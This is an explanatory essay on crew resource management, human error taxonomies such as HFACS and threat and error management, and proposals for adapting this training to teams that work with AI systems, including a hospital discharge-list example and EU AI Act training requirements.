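# Crew Resource Management and Human Factors Training for Managing Human Error in AI-Assisted Operations

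## Where crew resource management came from and what it teaches

Crew resource management (CRM) is training that teaches teams to use all available people, information and equipment to work safely. It covers how crew members talk to one another, share the work, check each other and reach decisions, which technical instruction leaves out. Airlines began developing it in 1979. The law now requires it for pilots and cabin crew, and hospitals, shipping companies and armed forces have also adopted it. In *Whither CRM?*, Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2026) expect that future courses will have to teach crews to challenge and verify what AI systems produce. Some researchers also want crews to treat such systems as teammates.

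### Three accidents

By the late 1960s and 1970s, jet engines, modern avionics and more automation had made mechanical failure much rarer, and most of the remaining airline accidents had to do with the crew, as Shively, Lachter and colleagues recount in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*. In December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines 401 let their aircraft descend into the Florida Everglades while they dealt with a faulty landing-gear indicator. In March 1977, in poor visibility at Tenerife, the captain of a KLM Boeing 747 began his take-off with a Pan American 747 still on the runway, and 583 people died. According to the trade magazine Pro Pilot, KLM's flight engineer warned the captain twice about the other aircraft, and the captain dismissed him.

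United Airlines Flight 173 led most directly to crew resource management training. On 28 December 1978 the flight, a DC-8 with 189 people on board, was approaching Portland, Oregon, when its landing gear dropped with a loud thump and a jolt. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979) reports that corrosion had let the right main gear fall freely, which disabled the switch that controlled its cockpit light. The flight engineer checked the visual indicators on the wings, which showed both main wheels down and locked. The airline's manual would then have allowed the captain to land.

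Instead, he circled at 5,000 feet while the crew went over the problem and the flight attendants prepared the passengers for a rough landing. The aircraft began its hold with about 13,334 pounds of fuel and burned about 220 pounds a minute. At that rate the fuel would last about 61 minutes, and the engines ran out of fuel after about 63.

All three men on the flight deck talked about fuel, but none of them said how many minutes of it were left. At about 17:49, the gauges showed 5,000 pounds. Shortly afterwards, the captain asked for landing figures based on another fifteen minutes in the air and three or four thousand pounds remaining. The flight engineer objected, "Not enough. Fifteen minutes is gonna really run us low on fuel here." At the rate the aircraft was burning fuel, it would have had about 1,500 pounds left at 18:05, the landing time the captain had given the company, rather than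 the 4,000 he was counting on. Nobody pressed the point, and the captain sent the flight engineer back to the cabin to check on the preparations. When the first officer announced that they were losing an engine, the captain asked why. The crew requested clearance to approach only after that, from about 19 nautical miles out. The aircraft crashed in a suburb six miles short of the airport, and ten people died.

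The NTSB attributed the accident to the captain's failure to monitor the fuel and to respond to his crew's remarks about it. It listed as a contributing factor that the other two crew members either did not grasp how critical the fuel was or did not communicate their concern successfully. The first officer's comments stayed indirect until an engine had stopped, and apparently nobody was specifically assigned to watch the fuel. The investigators saw a recurring problem, "a breakdown in cockpit management and teamwork". They recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates U.S. airlines, have them teach participative management to captains and assertiveness to everyone else in the cockpit.

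Three accidents show two ways poor teamwork can cause a crash. Eastern 401's crew stopped watching the altitude. At Tenerife and Portland, a crew member noticed the danger and spoke up, but this didn't change what the captain did. These accidents were singled out afterwards, so they can't be used to estimate how often poor teamwork causes crashes.

### From the 1979 workshop to threat and error management

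*A simulator study of the interaction of pilot workload with errors* (1979) provided more systematic evidence. H. P. Ruffell Smith observed airline crews on a complete simulated flight at two levels of workload, and recorded their heart rates and the aircraft's basic parameters. The average number of errors rose with workload but varied a great deal from crew to crew. The increase was associated with vigilance times and the number of days since a pilot's last flight, but not with rising heart rate. Shively and colleagues call the study a breakthrough because it suggested that a captain's style of leadership and communication was correlated with how well the whole crew performed. The correlation came from a single scenario, but it pointed to leadership and communication as skills an airline could try to teach.

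On 26 June 1979, less than three weeks after the NTSB adopted its report on United 173, NASA and the airline industry met in San Francisco for a three-day workshop on managing resources on the flight deck. Most writers date CRM from that meeting. According to Wikipedia's *Crew resource management*, 70 people from 32 organisations attended, and the NASA psychologist John Lauber coined the name, at first as "cockpit resource management". The Flight Safety Foundation (1995) traces the idea further back, to team training for US military flight crews in the 1950s and to a "crew concept" course that Pan American started in the 1970s after a run of accidents in the Pacific. United and KLM began their own courses at about the same time. Such programmes multiplied after the workshop. A decade later, Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues (1990) described civil and military versions in the United States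 and abroad, and noted that people often asked whether the training worked.

Writers on CRM often divide its history into six generations. First-generation courses, which ran until the early 1980s, tried to change pilots' attitudes. *Medical Teamwork and Patient Safety*, a review from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, says that airlines had hired many of their pilots from the military, and that these pilots brought a reluctance to question orders. Instructors therefore tried to make captains less authoritarian and first officers more assertive. Many courses drew on the Managerial Grid, a popular leadership programme with roots in manufacturing research, which taught managers to direct work while considering workers' feelings.

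Many pilots disliked the courses, which offered general ideas and very little they could put into practice. Shively and colleagues add that a personality assessment might predict how well a pilot would perform without showing the pilot how to improve. The psychologist Robert Helmreich had argued in an early paper that personality and situation together determine how a crew responds, and that this could be assessed most usefully by studying a full crew on a full mission.

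NASA held another conference in 1986, and the participants recommended teaching specific behaviours: communication, monitoring of the situation, decision making, and handling stress. Instructors would contrast effective and ineffective conduct in the cockpit. This shift to behaviour marks the second generation of the training, when "cockpit resource management" became "crew resource management", and it did much to win pilots over.

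In the third generation of CRM, in the early 1990s, airlines extended the training to cabin crew, dispatchers and maintenance staff. They also had to cover automation, because manufacturers had made automated navigation and engine control standard and pilots had become managers of information who intervened when something needed changing. AHRQ describes two kinds of mistake that came with the new equipment, in which the automation did something the crew had not expected or the crew failed to monitor it. Airlines responded with courses in automation management. CRM therefore adapted to automation some thirty years ago, but that automation flew the aircraft along a path the pilots had chosen, whereas newer systems can also suggest the path.

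From the mid-1990s, airlines taught and tested CRM together with technical flying. In the late 1990s, instructors began teaching from the premise that every crew will make errors. Since the early 2000s, CRM has centred on threat and error management, in which crews anticipate threats, catch errors and recover from unsafe states.

Dividing the history of CRM into six generations makes it look tidier than it was. Pollitt and colleagues think CRM changed slowly and piecemeal, and the evidence favours their view. The US armed forces still teach the seven skills they settled on in the 1990s. European regulators added resilience and the management of startle and surprise in one large revision in 2015, and attempts to announce a seventh generation have not caught on. Sources also disagree on dates. Shively and colleagues put the arrival of CRM programmes at the major airlines in the 1990s, while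 AHRQ dates the first ones to the 1980s. The generations make more sense as the order in which ideas appeared than as a description of what any airline taught in a particular year.

### What crews learn now

The current syllabus rests on a simple account of how crews get into trouble. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Crew Resource Management* describes a chain in which crew members communicate badly, so they lose track of the situation, their teamwork breaks down, and they make a bad decision. Lists of the skills meant to break this chain vary slightly by author, but most can be reduced to eight skills.

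| Skill | An example from the cockpit |
|---|---|
| Communication | The first officer repeats an instruction back, so that the captain can hear whether it arrived intact. |
| Briefing | Before departure the captain names the thunderstorms on the route and explains how the crew will keep clear of them. |
| Monitoring | The pilot flying announces a change of autopilot mode, and both pilots watch to see that the aircraft responds as intended. |
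| Workload management | While the captain runs the checklist for a failed system, the first officer both flies and handles the radio. |
| Leadership | The captain guides a newly qualified first officer closely and gives a very experienced one more room. |
| Assertiveness | The first officer tells the captain, unasked, that the fuel will last another twenty minutes. |
| Decision making | With a sick passenger on board, the crew compares two airports for distance, weather and nearby hospitals before choosing. |
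| Situation awareness | One pilot heard a clearance to 27,000 feet and the other heard 26,000, so they ask the controller before descending. |

Several of these skills were missing on United 173. The captain briefed the first flight attendant without setting a time limit, although the manual called for one. He assigned nobody to watch the fuel, and his colleagues hinted about it when they needed to state a number. Shively and colleagues add adaptability, because people tend to stay with a plan after it has stopped making sense, as the crew seems to have done while circling for an hour. Under the principle of "what is right, not who is right", the captain still decides, but is supposed to hear what everyone else knows first.

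CRM is one part of human factors, the study of how people perform in work systems, together with the training and design based on it. The wider field also covers cognition, ergonomics, organisations and the way people interact with technology. United 173 illustrates the difference. The airline had recently fitted new fuel gauges with three-figure displays. Pilots had to multiply the reading for a single tank by 100 and the reading for the total by 1,000. The captain may have mixed up the two scales in the last minutes, when the crash was already inevitable. The NTSB found no sign of such confusion earlier in the flight, but it still recommended that the engineers who approve aircraft changes look out for similar instruments with different scales. That recommendation is human factors work on the equipment, while teaching a first officer to speak plainly about the fuel is CRM. The distinction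 matters here because a team that keeps misreading an AI system may need a better display more than another course.

### When one member of the team is a machine

In an AI-assisted operation, a person acts on an AI system's output or supervises its actions, and remains responsible for the result. For example, if a passenger falls ill, a system on board might recommend an airport to divert to. The pilot has to judge that advice, and may have information about nearby hospitals that the system lacks. The aircraft stays on its course until the pilot decides. In a different kind of operation, the system has authority to follow a route on its own, but must alert the pilot and request confirmation if it detects a hazard. Shively and colleagues call this kind of rule a working agreement. It sets in advance whether the person or the automation does a task, and under what conditions. Here the aircraft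 keeps going unless someone intervenes, so the pilot has to keep watching even though there may be nothing to judge for hours.

Automation bias is over-reliance on automated output. It can lead a crew to make errors of commission, such as diverting without checking to a recommended airport where the weather has turned bad, or errors of omission, such as missing a storm because the system raised no alert. Pollitt and colleagues warn that highly autonomous cockpits may make the problem worse.

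The aim is calibrated reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. Assume also that a pilot who rejects a wrong recommendation finds the right answer, while a pilot who rejects a right one makes a worse choice. A pilot who accepts everything makes 90 right decisions and catches no errors. A pilot who rejects 30 recommendations, including all ten wrong ones, catches every error but also discards 20 good recommendations, and so makes only 80 right decisions. Training that only makes people doubt the system can therefore leave them making worse decisions than before. Any test of such training has to count the good advice people reject as well as the bad advice they catch.

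CRM's founders built the training around people, and some of it depends on facts about people that have no counterpart in software. Assertiveness training, for example, exists because junior officers hesitate to challenge captains. Shively and colleagues point out that automation can be assumed to have no such fear, but the person in charge still has to listen. United 173's flight engineer did say that fifteen minutes was too long. Other habits, such as announcing an action and then watching its result, might carry over with little change. The question is which parts of the training still work when one member of the team is a machine, and whether they reduce the errors and rule-breaking that lead to accidents.

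## Errors, violations and how crews are taught to manage them

People miss safety checks because they forget them or because they decide to skip them, and a reminder helps only with forgetting. Anyone choosing a training course therefore needs to know which kind of failure the team is prone to. Specialists in aviation, medicine and heavy industry commonly classify failures using a scheme that the psychologist James Reason published in 1990.

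### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Reason separated errors from violations, and divided errors into slips, lapses and mistakes. A person who makes a slip has the right plan but carries it out wrongly, for example by pressing the wrong button. A person who has a lapse forgets part of the plan, such as one step of a procedure. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, both are common in well-practised work that people do without concentrating, so experts are also prone to them.

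A mistake is a decision error, in which the person does what they intended but the choice was wrong. Some mistakes come from applying a rule where it doesn't fit, which people tend to do when a new situation resembles an old one. Others happen when no rule exists and the person has to work out an answer.

A violation is a deliberate departure from a known rule. HSE stresses that people rarely mean any harm by it. They usually want to get the job done, and often the task or the equipment makes the proper procedure awkward.

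Telling people to take more care is a poor remedy for all of these. HSE's *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* describes a farm where a driver reversed a manure spreader over a colleague. Everyone on the farm had believed there would be no accidents if they all took care, but the tractor had no rear-view mirrors and the colleague's boots had worn smooth.

Training doesn't eliminate slips and lapses, and HSE lists relying on it to do so among the common pitfalls. Better design makes them less likely. HSA's *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, guidance from the Irish safety regulator, also recommends independent cross-checks of critical tasks, fewer interruptions, enough time, and alarms that help people notice what they have done. Training works much better for mistakes. The Irish guidance suggests writing procedures for abnormal situations, drilling them regularly, and giving staff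 flowcharts and other decision aids.

More practice won't prevent violations, because the person already knows what the rule requires. HSE advises finding out why people break it. Managers may then need to rewrite an impractical rule with help from the staff who have to follow it, explain what the rule is for, or make violations easier to detect. *Predicting Errors, Violations, and Safety Participation Behavior at Nuclear Power Plants* summarises earlier research that fits this advice. That research links violations more to attitudes and social factors, and errors more to the limits of a person's ability to process information. HSE warns that managers often take a mistake for a violation when the person had never learned the safe procedure.

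There is less reason to expect a CRM course to reduce violations than to reduce errors, unless managers also change the rules or start enforcing them. Instructors can teach cross-checking, let crews rehearse decisions, and perhaps change what colleagues tolerate from one another, but they can't fix a rule that nobody can follow on a busy day.

### The four levels of HFACS

Reason also argued that front-line staff contribute only the last of the failures that lead to an accident. He described four levels of failure, from the organisation's top management down to the operator. The model became known as "Swiss cheese" because an accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, admired the model but complained that it never specified what the holes were. To identify them, they analysed more than 300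 US naval aviation accidents, then refined their categories with data from the Army, the Air Force and civilian agencies. Investigators use the resulting system, HFACS, to classify the human causes of an accident.

| Level | What it covers | An aviation example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors and violations by the people doing the work | A crew working on a warning light fails to notice that the aircraft is descending. |
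| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The state those people are in, and how well they work together | The pilots are tired and have not agreed who is flying. |
| Unsafe supervision | Poor oversight, bad planning, and known problems that a supervisor leaves alone | A scheduler pairs a dictatorial captain with a very junior co-pilot. |
| Organisational influences | Budgets, working climate and company procedures | Management saves money by cutting training and flight time. |

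At the lowest level, Shappell and Wiegmann distinguish three kinds of error. Skill-based errors include Reason's slips and lapses, and poor technique. Decision errors, which Reason calls mistakes, consist of following the wrong procedure, choosing badly between options, or inventing a poor solution to an unfamiliar problem. Perceptual errors happen when a pilot responds wrongly to a misleading impression. For example, pilots on a night approach over dark, featureless ground tend to feel higher than they are. Having this illusion is not an error unless the pilot descends to correct for it instead of trusting the instruments.

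Violations are either routine or exceptional. Shappell and Wiegmann compare a driver who always does 64 mph in a 55 mph zone with one who does 105 mph once. The first driver breaks the rule habitually, and the police tolerate it. An investigator who finds a routine violation should therefore look further up the supervisory chain for whoever is failing to enforce the rule. Exceptional violations are much harder for an organisation to manage because they are neither typical of the person nor tolerated by management, and they are difficult to predict.

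The U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022) uses "known deviations" instead of violations and divides them into three codes. A work-around is a deviation that the person thought was the best course at the time, perhaps because they lacked staff or tools. Normalised deviance is a shortcut that the whole unit takes. Indiscipline, the one code that places the problem mainly with the individual, applies only when someone knew the standard and ignored it without cause or need.

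The second level includes poor CRM, which is called "crew resource mismanagement". One accident can have causes at several levels, and Shappell and Wiegmann use Eastern Air Lines 401 to illustrate two of them. The crew's fixation on the light was a skill-based error, and not assigning anyone to watch the instruments was a failure of coordination.

Some evidence suggests that different types of error have different underlying causes. The naval psychologist Andrew Miranda analysed 95 severe US naval aviation mishaps, and the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society summarised his analysis in *Going beyond 'human error'* (2018). Performance errors were linked to disorientation, attention and the design of displays and controls. Judgement errors were more likely to involve supervisors or organisations that had put the aviators in riskier situations. Training the aviators in decision making would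 not address those supervisory and organisational causes.

### How well analysts agree

If an airline counts decision errors to decide what to teach, its analysts need to mean the same thing by the term. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai (2013) had 125 people with similar HFACS training sort 95 causes from real accident reports. She measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By the usual standard for this measure, 0.80 is reliable and anything below 0.67 is not.

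Agreement between coders was 0.79 when they chose among the four levels and 0.67 when they chose among the 19 categories. Within unsafe acts, agreement was best for routine violations (0.76) and perceptual errors (0.72), lower for exceptional violations (0.63), and poor for skill-based errors (0.56) and decision errors (0.46). For one item on the list, 66 per cent of coders chose decision error and 31 per cent chose skill-based error. Confusing the two can lead to the wrong remedy, because decision errors mostly call for training and skill-based errors mostly call for design and cross-checks.

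Investigators probably agree less than this in practice, because they first have to decide what the causes were. Ergai's coders received causes that had already been identified, five for each category. When Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) published the study in a journal, they called the system reliable in the abstract and mentioned only "additional opportunities for improving HFACS training and implementation". The abstract omits the poor agreement on decision errors.

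The wider literature on the system's reliability is disputed. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable agreement, especially where coders had more training and kept to the original categories. Two of the three reviewers had created the system. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected in a letter that the review relied on misleading overall scores. The military version had nearly 150 detailed codes, and analysts easily agree that most of them don't apply to a given accident. In an overall score, this agreement hides their disagreement about the rest. By Burnham's count, five of the six studies that specifically tested agreement had found it inadequate. The Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents for this reason.

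Shappell replied that the military had added the detailed codes itself, and that the Air Force should have cut them down before giving up on the framework. That is a fair defence of the four levels, but it does not cover decision errors, which have been in HFACS from the start. An organisation that reports a fall in decision errors after a course should also report how well its coders agreed.

AI makes errors harder to classify. Lv, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) Applications in Transportation Human Factors* that the system captures dependence on automation and misplaced trust poorly. The original version has no category for automation bias. One analyst might file a case under decision errors, another under skill-based errors of attention, and a third under "adverse mental states", where Shappell and Wiegmann put complacency.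 So two hospitals with identical problems could report quite different statistics.

### Threat and error management, step by step

Investigators use HFACS mostly after an accident, whereas threat and error management (TEM) is for crews to use during the flight. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) compares TEM to defensive driving, which teaches people who can already drive how to keep a margin of safety.

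A threat comes from outside the crew and makes the flight more complicated. It may be a thunderstorm, a broken instrument or somebody else's error, such as a dispatcher's wrong figure for the fuel load. An error comes from the crew. If the crew doesn't deal with it, the aircraft may end up in an "undesired state", meaning a position, speed or configuration that clearly reduces safety, such as approaching the runway too fast.

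The crew's first task is to anticipate problems. Before departure they read the weather reports, discuss what might go wrong and decide how they will respond. They may prepare for a second runway in case the controller changes the plan late, or load extra fuel in case the destination airport closes.

Next, crews try to catch errors early. One pilot checks what the other has entered, both watch the aircraft's response, and either can question the plan. Merritt and Klinect remark that a crew cannot manage an error that nobody has detected. In the airline flights they observed, crews missed or did not respond to about 45 per cent of errors.

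The last step is to recover, and Merritt and Klinect's rule is "Recover first, analyse the causes later." If a crew means to land on runway 26L but enters the approach for 26R, the parallel runway, and their cross-check misses the error, the aircraft starts flying towards the wrong runway. Merritt and Klinect would have the pilots disconnect the autopilot and fly to the correct runway by hand before trying to find out what is wrong with the automation.

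Unlike Reason, Merritt and Klinect count deliberate shortcuts as a type of error in TEM, "intentional noncompliance". They say that high rates of it often mean an airline has too many procedures. But crews have to handle shortcuts differently from slips. A pilot who has dialled in the wrong altitude will usually be glad to be told, while one who has skipped a checklist on purpose already knows, so a colleague who speaks up has to challenge the decision.

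### One missing blood thinner, four causes

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to draft the medicine list for each patient going home. One patient takes apixaban, a blood thinner that lowers the risk of stroke from an irregular heartbeat. The doctors paused it for an operation and want the patient to restart it on leaving hospital, but the draft omits it. The hospital's rules require a pharmacist to compare every draft with the patient's earlier prescriptions and the ward's records before signing. The pharmacist signs, and the patient goes home without apixaban and has a stroke three weeks later.

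The pharmacist may have had a lapse. While comparing the lists, they notice that apixaban is missing and mean to ring the doctor, but a nurse interrupts with an urgent question. By the time the pharmacist returns to the screen, they have forgotten about the call.

In a decision error, the pharmacist would instead see the gap but wrongly conclude that the surgeons had stopped apixaban for good because of the risk of bleeding. Doctors sometimes do stop it for that reason, so the same reasoning could be sound for another patient.

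With automation bias, the pharmacist never notices the gap. They open the records but look up only the medicines in the draft. Those are all correct, the system has raised no alert, and the list looks finished, so the pharmacist believes they have done the check.

A pharmacist who commits a violation knows they have skipped a required check. For example, six patients are waiting for their medicines and the drafts have been right for months, so the pharmacist signs without opening the records. The violation is routine if the whole department does this at busy times and the manager lets it go, and exceptional if the pharmacist has never done it before and nobody else does it.

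In TEM, the missing line in the draft is a threat because it comes from outside, like the dispatcher's wrong fuel figure. The pharmacist's error is signing the incomplete list, and the unsafe state is the patient being at home without apixaban. TEM could be applied to each version as follows.

| Cause | Anticipate the threat | Catch the error | Once the patient is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse | Expect interruptions, and write down each query as it arises. | The software refuses a signature while a query is open. | Protect discharge work from interruptions. |
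| Decision error | Treat every paused medicine as a likely source of confusion. | Tell the doctor, "I'm assuming apixaban has stopped for good," and wait for an answer. | Have doctors record a restart date whenever they pause a medicine, and use the case in training. |
| Automation bias | Expect omissions, and list the patient's regular medicines before opening the draft. | A colleague compares the records without having seen the draft. | Show staff which omissions the system has made. |
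| Violation | Expect pressure on busy days, and agree who may hold up a discharge. | A supervisor samples signed lists and looks for signs of the comparison. | Find out why staff skip the check, fix the workload or the rule, then enforce it. |

Recovery is the same in all four cases. If someone spots the omission before the stroke, they contact the patient at once, ask a doctor whether and how to restart the apixaban, and get it to the patient if the doctor agrees. Afterwards, they can find out why the system left it out.

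The hospital will struggle to tell afterwards which version happened, because the signed list looks the same each time and a pharmacist who deliberately skipped the check has good reason to say they forgot. Real cases may also have more than one cause. *Prescribing errors by junior doctors* sorted hospital errors by Reason's types and found that some fitted several at once.

A federal court in Alabama ruled on a real example from another profession in July 2025, in *Johnson v. Dunn*. A partner at the law firm Butler Snow had used ChatGPT to add citations to two court motions without looking up the cases, although lawyers have a duty to verify what they cite. The citations were false. He told the court he had been in a hurry. The colleague who filed the motions had not checked the additions either. The judge publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case, but did not sanction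 the firm, which had warned its staff about the risks of AI.

The partner's part looks like a violation under time pressure. His colleague's part resembles what Miranda found in the naval mishaps, where crew members each expected somebody else to be responsible for a task. Two lawyers handled the motions and neither checked the citations, so adding a second person achieves little unless that person has an explicit job.

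### Threats that nobody listed

The pharmacist's table works because somebody anticipated omissions. Dekker and Lundström (2006), in *From threat and error management (TEM) to resilience*, doubt that safety can rest on such foresight, because there are threats that nobody in the industry has imagined. In their extreme example, United Airlines Flight 232, an engine failure cut every hydraulic line on a DC-10 and left the pilots without normal controls. The pilots worked out how to steer by varying the power of the two remaining engines, and many people on board survived the crash landing.

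Dekker and Lundström also think that TEM's definitions are too tidy. In their view, what counts as a threat depends on the pilot, since a situation that alarms one can be routine for another. The crew has to decide whether the situation is dangerous, and that decision often depends more on who has authority than on who understands the problem. An instructor who ticks off threats from a prepared list will miss this. For the same reason, they see no use in counting the threats a crew has managed, especially since a poor decision can still turn out well.

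Dekker and Lundström's complaint about foresight applies more to TEM taught as a checklist than to TEM as Merritt and Klinect describe it. Merritt and Klinect tell pilots to accept that something will probably go wrong and that they "can't know exactly what it will be or when it will happen". For them, anticipating a threat means staying alert as well as making lists. Their last step doesn't depend on foresight either, since the crew heading for 26R can recover without knowing how the wrong runway got into the computer.

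How a team checks affects whether it catches errors nobody foresaw. Suppose the drafting system copied a dose from another patient with the same surname, an error nobody at the hospital had considered. A pharmacist who had learned only to look for omissions would miss it, but one who compared every line with the patient's records would catch it. That comparison fails if the records themselves are wrong, so staff still have to take a warning from the patient or a nurse seriously.

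The point about authority is harder to answer, and Merritt and Klinect's definitions don't really deal with it. If a junior pharmacist thinks the missing apixaban is dangerous and a senior doctor considers the list settled, TEM doesn't determine who is right. Dekker and Lundström would have crews prepare for such disagreements. A captain can say in the briefing that the first officer should take over if the approach becomes unstable, and that they will sort out any disagreement on the ground. Dekker and Lundström also recommend that crews keep discussing risk when everything looks safe and not treat past success as a guarantee. Both habits would be useful on a ward where the drafts have been right for months.

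## The case for treating AI as a crew member, and the objections

In the hospital example, the drafting system was outside the team, and its omission was a threat for the pharmacist to catch. Shively and colleagues, of NASA and San José State University, argued in 2018 that automation had advanced so far that it "can and should be treated as a teammate". If so, much of CRM should carry over to work with AI. The risk is that the idea is wrong and courses built on it teach people to trust a machine as they would a colleague.

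### The NASA argument

The argument starts from two claims about automation that hardly anyone would dispute today. The first is that automation used to replace muscle or carry out fixed instructions, but can now suggest a course of action and monitor both the surroundings and the operator. The second is that it is brittle, meaning it can fail badly in conditions its designers didn't plan for. Shively and colleagues mention self-driving cars that had to call a human for help when they met a person directing traffic.

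They then compare automation research with aviation forty years earlier. On United 173, the flight engineer knew the fuel was running short, but his warning didn't change the captain's decision. A similar loss of knowledge occurs when a pilot dismisses a correct alert, or when a system has no way to take in what the pilot knows. The comparison fits the loss of information better than its causes, because captains ignored their juniors largely because of rank, whereas a pilot may ignore an alarm because the last five were false.

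Supporters of treating AI as a crew member cite CRM as the remedy that worked for human crews. Shively and colleagues believe that years of attention to teamwork contributed to aviation's safety record, but they do not measure how much, and they note that engines and avionics also improved. Pollitt and colleagues describe two large reviews in which trainees liked CRM and reported better attitudes and behaviour, but neither review could determine whether it made organisations safer.

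The last step depends on the assumption that habits which work between two people will also work between a person and a machine. The 2018 paper is conceptual and contains no experiment testing this. Someone could accept the rest of the argument and still reject its conclusion.

### Two proposals in one

Shively and colleagues conclude that airlines should revise their CRM courses to cover automated teammates, and that engineers should use CRM research when designing those teammates. An airline can make the first change itself by retraining its pilots on equipment it already owns, but it depends on manufacturers to change how the equipment behaves.

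Nearly all their detail concerns the machine. They say little about training, except that airlines should review their courses and that captains may need extensive instruction in what the automation can and can't do.

| CRM skill | What engineers would build |
|---|---|
| Briefing | An interface through which the crew tells the system about its concerns, since the digital flight plan covers only part of what a crew discusses |
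| Communication | A profile of each person's preferences that follows them from one workstation to the next |
| Decision making | A "scratch pad" where the pilot enters a plan and the system predicts its risk, fuel use and arrival time |
| Monitoring | Sensors that track the pilot's heart rate and gaze, and a display that shows the pilot whether the automation is working as intended |
| Situation awareness | A way for either the pilot or the system to call for a new briefing when their actions seem inconsistent |

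According to Shively and colleagues, automation in 2018 typically couldn't evaluate a human's plan, give reasons for its own, or compare the two. Systems built on large language models now do all three in ordinary language, so the technical obstacle to treating AI as a crew member has shrunk, although the reasons these systems give can be well phrased and still wrong.

The most radical proposal is to have the automation monitor the pilot. If a pilot strayed far from the flight plan without a plausible explanation, the automation might contact air traffic control or, in an extreme case, take over the aircraft. It might also take over if the pilot fell unconscious. Human crews offer a precedent, since a first officer can do the same for a captain. But Shively and colleagues also expect a human to lead the team and be responsible for its performance, which is hard to reconcile with letting a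 machine remove the leader. Whoever decides in advance what counts as a plausible explanation also holds some of the captain's authority.

Good machine design can sometimes prevent an emergency that training could only help a crew survive. *Deficits in Cognitive Resilience of Commercial Pilots* (Miller and Holley, 2023) discusses the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302. In each, a faulty sensor triggered an automated system that pushed the nose down, and simultaneous warnings overwhelmed the pilots. Better training might have helped them recover, but the emergency might not have occurred if the system had cross-checked a second sensor before acting.

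### What others would teach

Miller and Holley would add training in a skill called "digital flight deck management" to the CRM syllabus. Pilots would learn to recognise when the automation or its data had gone wrong, ask whether they knew the cause, and organise the work of solving the problem before it overloaded them. They could practise this in simulators, for example with jammed navigation signals.

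Miller and Holley base their case on accident and incident reports. They attribute 12 of 197 US airline accidents between 2011 and 2021 to errors involving computer information or automation. Those 12 include three of the period's seven fatal accidents, which is a high share of a very small number. Their other main figure is misleading. Of 50 GPS reports from March 2022, 72 per cent described a failure affecting the flight, compared with 18 per cent in March 2018. Miller and Holley write instead that incidents of this kind have increased by as much as 72 per cent. Of the 36 failures in the 2022 reports, 24 were reports of jamming, which is outside interference and reveals little about how well pilots work with their automation.

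The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) is more cautious about what carries over from human teams. Its committee of American experts found plenty of material for training people to work with one another and none specifically for people working with AI. It considered three established methods:

- Procedural training, in which a team repeats a standard routine.
- Cross-training, in which members learn one another's jobs.
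- Perturbation training, in which an instructor disrupts the task so that the team has to adapt.

Perturbation training has sometimes worked better than cross-training in human teams. The committee thought it might suit teams that include AI, which need to practise with both accurate and inaccurate systems to cope when one fails. It still wanted researchers to test every method on these teams, because it considered them "fundamentally different" from human teams. Part of its reasoning was a concern that machines couldn't follow natural language, which is no longer much of an obstacle. But better language skills don't show that the methods will transfer.

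*Training Challenges in Human – Artificial Intelligence (AI) Teaming in Aviation* (Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry, 2026) proposes adding AI to the training that airlines are already moving towards, in which instructors assess observable behaviour and use data from real flights to choose scenarios. In some scenarios, the AI would behave ambiguously and there would be no clear right answer. Instructors would assess whether pilots noticed their own confusion, said so, and acted in time to clear it up. This is the most specific of the proposals about what an instructor should look for. However, without a right answer, the instructor can judge how the pilot behaved but not whether the pilot was right to rely on the AI, so a course would also need scenarios with known answers. The study is qualitative, and Ziakkas and colleagues did not test the training.

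Outside aviation, Goldberg and Waltz's *Bridging the Gap* (2025) proposes that people who control satellites or track objects in orbit should learn CRM, with a separate syllabus for each job. They treat AI mainly as a reason for the training, because as automation takes over routine work, operators spend long periods watching and then have to respond suddenly. They suggest mixing unexpected alerts into training to keep operators expecting something to happen. The other skills they list are for dealing with people. They support their case with past disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, when engineers' warnings were not effectively passed up the chain. Such cases show why an organisation needs good communication, but not that a course would make anyone better at supervising AI. Goldberg and Waltz do plan to study operators at work before they write the syllabus.

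Takacs and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious proposal. As Pollitt and colleagues describe it, Takacs's team wants an "AI-CRM" framework that treats the system as a full teammate, and expects AI to handle most monitoring and routine tasks while pilots remain critical in emergencies. Pollitt and colleagues think any such framework would have to cover trust, workload and the pilot's authority, among other things, but they report no trial of one.

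They also give a practical reason to doubt that a new module would achieve much. The CRM syllabus is already crowded because regulators tend to add topics after accidents. Regulators also don't specify what to teach on each topic, so an airline short of time could cover AI in a few slides.

### What the law requires

In July 2026, European Union lawmakers weakened one of the AI Act's two provisions on training and postponed the other. The weakened provision, Article 4, deals with "AI literacy", roughly the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. It used to require organisations that supply or use AI to ensure that their staff had AI literacy. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they only have to take measures to support its development, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The lawmakers cited the burden on smaller companies. A short online course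 could plausibly satisfy the new requirement.

Article 26 is stricter, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organisation that uses such a system must assign its oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm summary, gives the new deadlines as December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products.

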